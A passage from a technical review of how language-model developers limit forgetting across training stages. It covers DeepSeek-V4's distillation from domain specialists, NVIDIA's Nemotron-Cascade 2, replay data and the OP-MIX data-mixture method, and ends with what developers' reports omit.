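Another approach is to train a separate model for each domain and then combine them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this for two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek trained each specialist with SFT and then RL. The company's previous pipeline, for DeepSeek-V3.2, had combined the domains in a mixed RL stage. For V4, it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, which trains a single student model to match more than ten specialists by minimising

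Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ),

where π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist.

The student generates the answers, and the specialist for that kind of task supplies the target probabilities for each token. Estimating the KL divergence from only the token that the student generated takes less computation, but DeepSeek found that this made training unstable. It instead used the probabilities of all the possible tokens, of which there are more than 100,000.

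The specialists train separately, but the final stage covers all the domains together. If each specialist teaches only its own domain, the final stage's objective has the same form as the coverage sum, with the distance from a specialist replacing the loss on each family. A maths specialist could then lose its ability to write code without harming the final model, because a different specialist teaches code.

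DeepSeek says this method largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL or merging weights. Its description of the method gives no figures comparing it with the stage it replaced, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes RL on one domain after another as very resistant to forgetting, but says that scores can fall as the RL tasks become more complex. To recover these losses, NVIDIA added distillation to the sequence of RL stages, using the best checkpoint for each domain from earlier in the run as a teacher.

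The second version also mixed more of its data than the first. Its developers combined two SFT stages into one and trained some RL domains together if they had similar answer formats, took about as long to check and interfered little with one another. They kept separate stages for the domains they considered most important.

The final model has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Yang, Liu and colleagues compare it with Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model. The new model scored higher on LiveCodeBench (87.2 against 68.3) and on IFBench, a test of instruction following (82.9 against 71.5). It scored slightly lower at calling software tools (52.9 against 53.8) and at translation (84.1 against 86.2). They credit the training method for the overall improvement, but the fine-tuning data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the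 method's effect.

Developers can use a base model's own general answers as replay data when they fine-tune it into a specialised model. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a model whose fine-tuning data included 110,000 general examples written by its base model. The developers checked the examples with programs and human reviewers, and removed some when benchmark scores declined. The paper doesn't report how much forgetting this prevented.

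### Choosing the mixture at every stage

Whichever schedule developers choose, they have to decide how much of each family to include. Testing every mixture with a full training run would cost too much. Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, propose a cheaper method, OP-MIX, that works in pretraining, mid-training and instruction tuning. When new data arrives, it has four steps:

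1. Starting from the current model, train one LoRA addition on each new family and one on the existing mixture.
2. Average these additions in many different proportions, and measure the loss of each combination on every family.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the loss from the proportions, and choose the proportions with the lowest average loss. A penalty discourages mixtures far from one chosen in advance.
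4. Train the full model on data in those proportions.

The old families keep their relative proportions. If the old mixture was half web text and half code, and the method assigns 30% to old data, each gets 15%.

The method assumes that averaging two LoRA additions has about the same effect as training on a mixture. Let ε₁ be the largest error from averaging separately fine-tuned models instead of training on the mixture, and ε₂ the largest further error from using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues prove that the chosen mixture is at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂) worse than the best one on the objective the method minimises. The factor of two arises because the method can underestimate the objective for the chosen mixture and overestimate it for the best one.

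The researchers tested OP-MIX in mid-training on models with 150 to 530 million weights, which had been pretrained on C4 web text. They added five new sources one at a time, including scientific papers, Reddit posts and maths pages, and used five orders so that each source appeared once in every position. Training on each source with no old data caused severe forgetting. OP-MIX's mixtures gave an average loss 0.9% above that of the best mixture, compared with 2.9% for a fixed 10% of old data.

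The results nearly matched those of retraining on all the data each time a new source arrived, with up to 66% less computation. Retraining on everything after each of five equal datasets arrives takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of training, whereas adding them one at a time takes five, which is 67% less. A developer who already has all five datasets could train on them together once, also for five units, so the saving applies to developers whose data arrives over time.

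Averaging the LoRA additions into the model, with no further training, did significantly worse than training on the chosen mixture. Averaged weights can evidently be good enough to predict which mixture will work even when they don't make a good final model. This fits Harmon and colleagues' mixed results with merging.

For instruction tuning, Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on tool use, science and medicine in turn. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with OP-MIX reached an average accuracy of 60.0%, about the same as self-distillation (60.2%), and used 95% less computation because the model didn't have to generate its own training answers. Combining the two methods gave 61.9%. The experiments didn't cover reinforcement learning (RL) or models of the size that large developers release, and it is unclear how well the method would work with dozens of families.

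### What the developers' reports leave out

A new training stage usually changes the data, the training method and the length of training at once. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the switch from SFT to RLHF introduced new prompts, replaced supplied answers with the model's own, and added about 800 training steps. The developers' explanation for the fall in instruction following is plausible, but they didn't vary these factors separately.

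Developers test many recipes and checkpoints and release the ones that work, so a study of released models will tend to find less forgetting than a typical first attempt would cause. This may be one reason Harmon and colleagues found milder losses than earlier fine-tuning experiments did. Developers seldom publish failed recipes, and when they do, the description may be as brief as NVIDIA's "much worse results".

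NVIDIA's stage-by-stage tables cover knowledge, open-ended requests, instruction following, maths and code, but not translation or refusals of harmful requests. Readers therefore can't tell from the tables what happened to those two abilities, even though the SFT data included safety examples. Outsiders can test them only if the developers release the checkpoints from before and after each stage. They could then run the same item-by-item comparison on any ability they chose.
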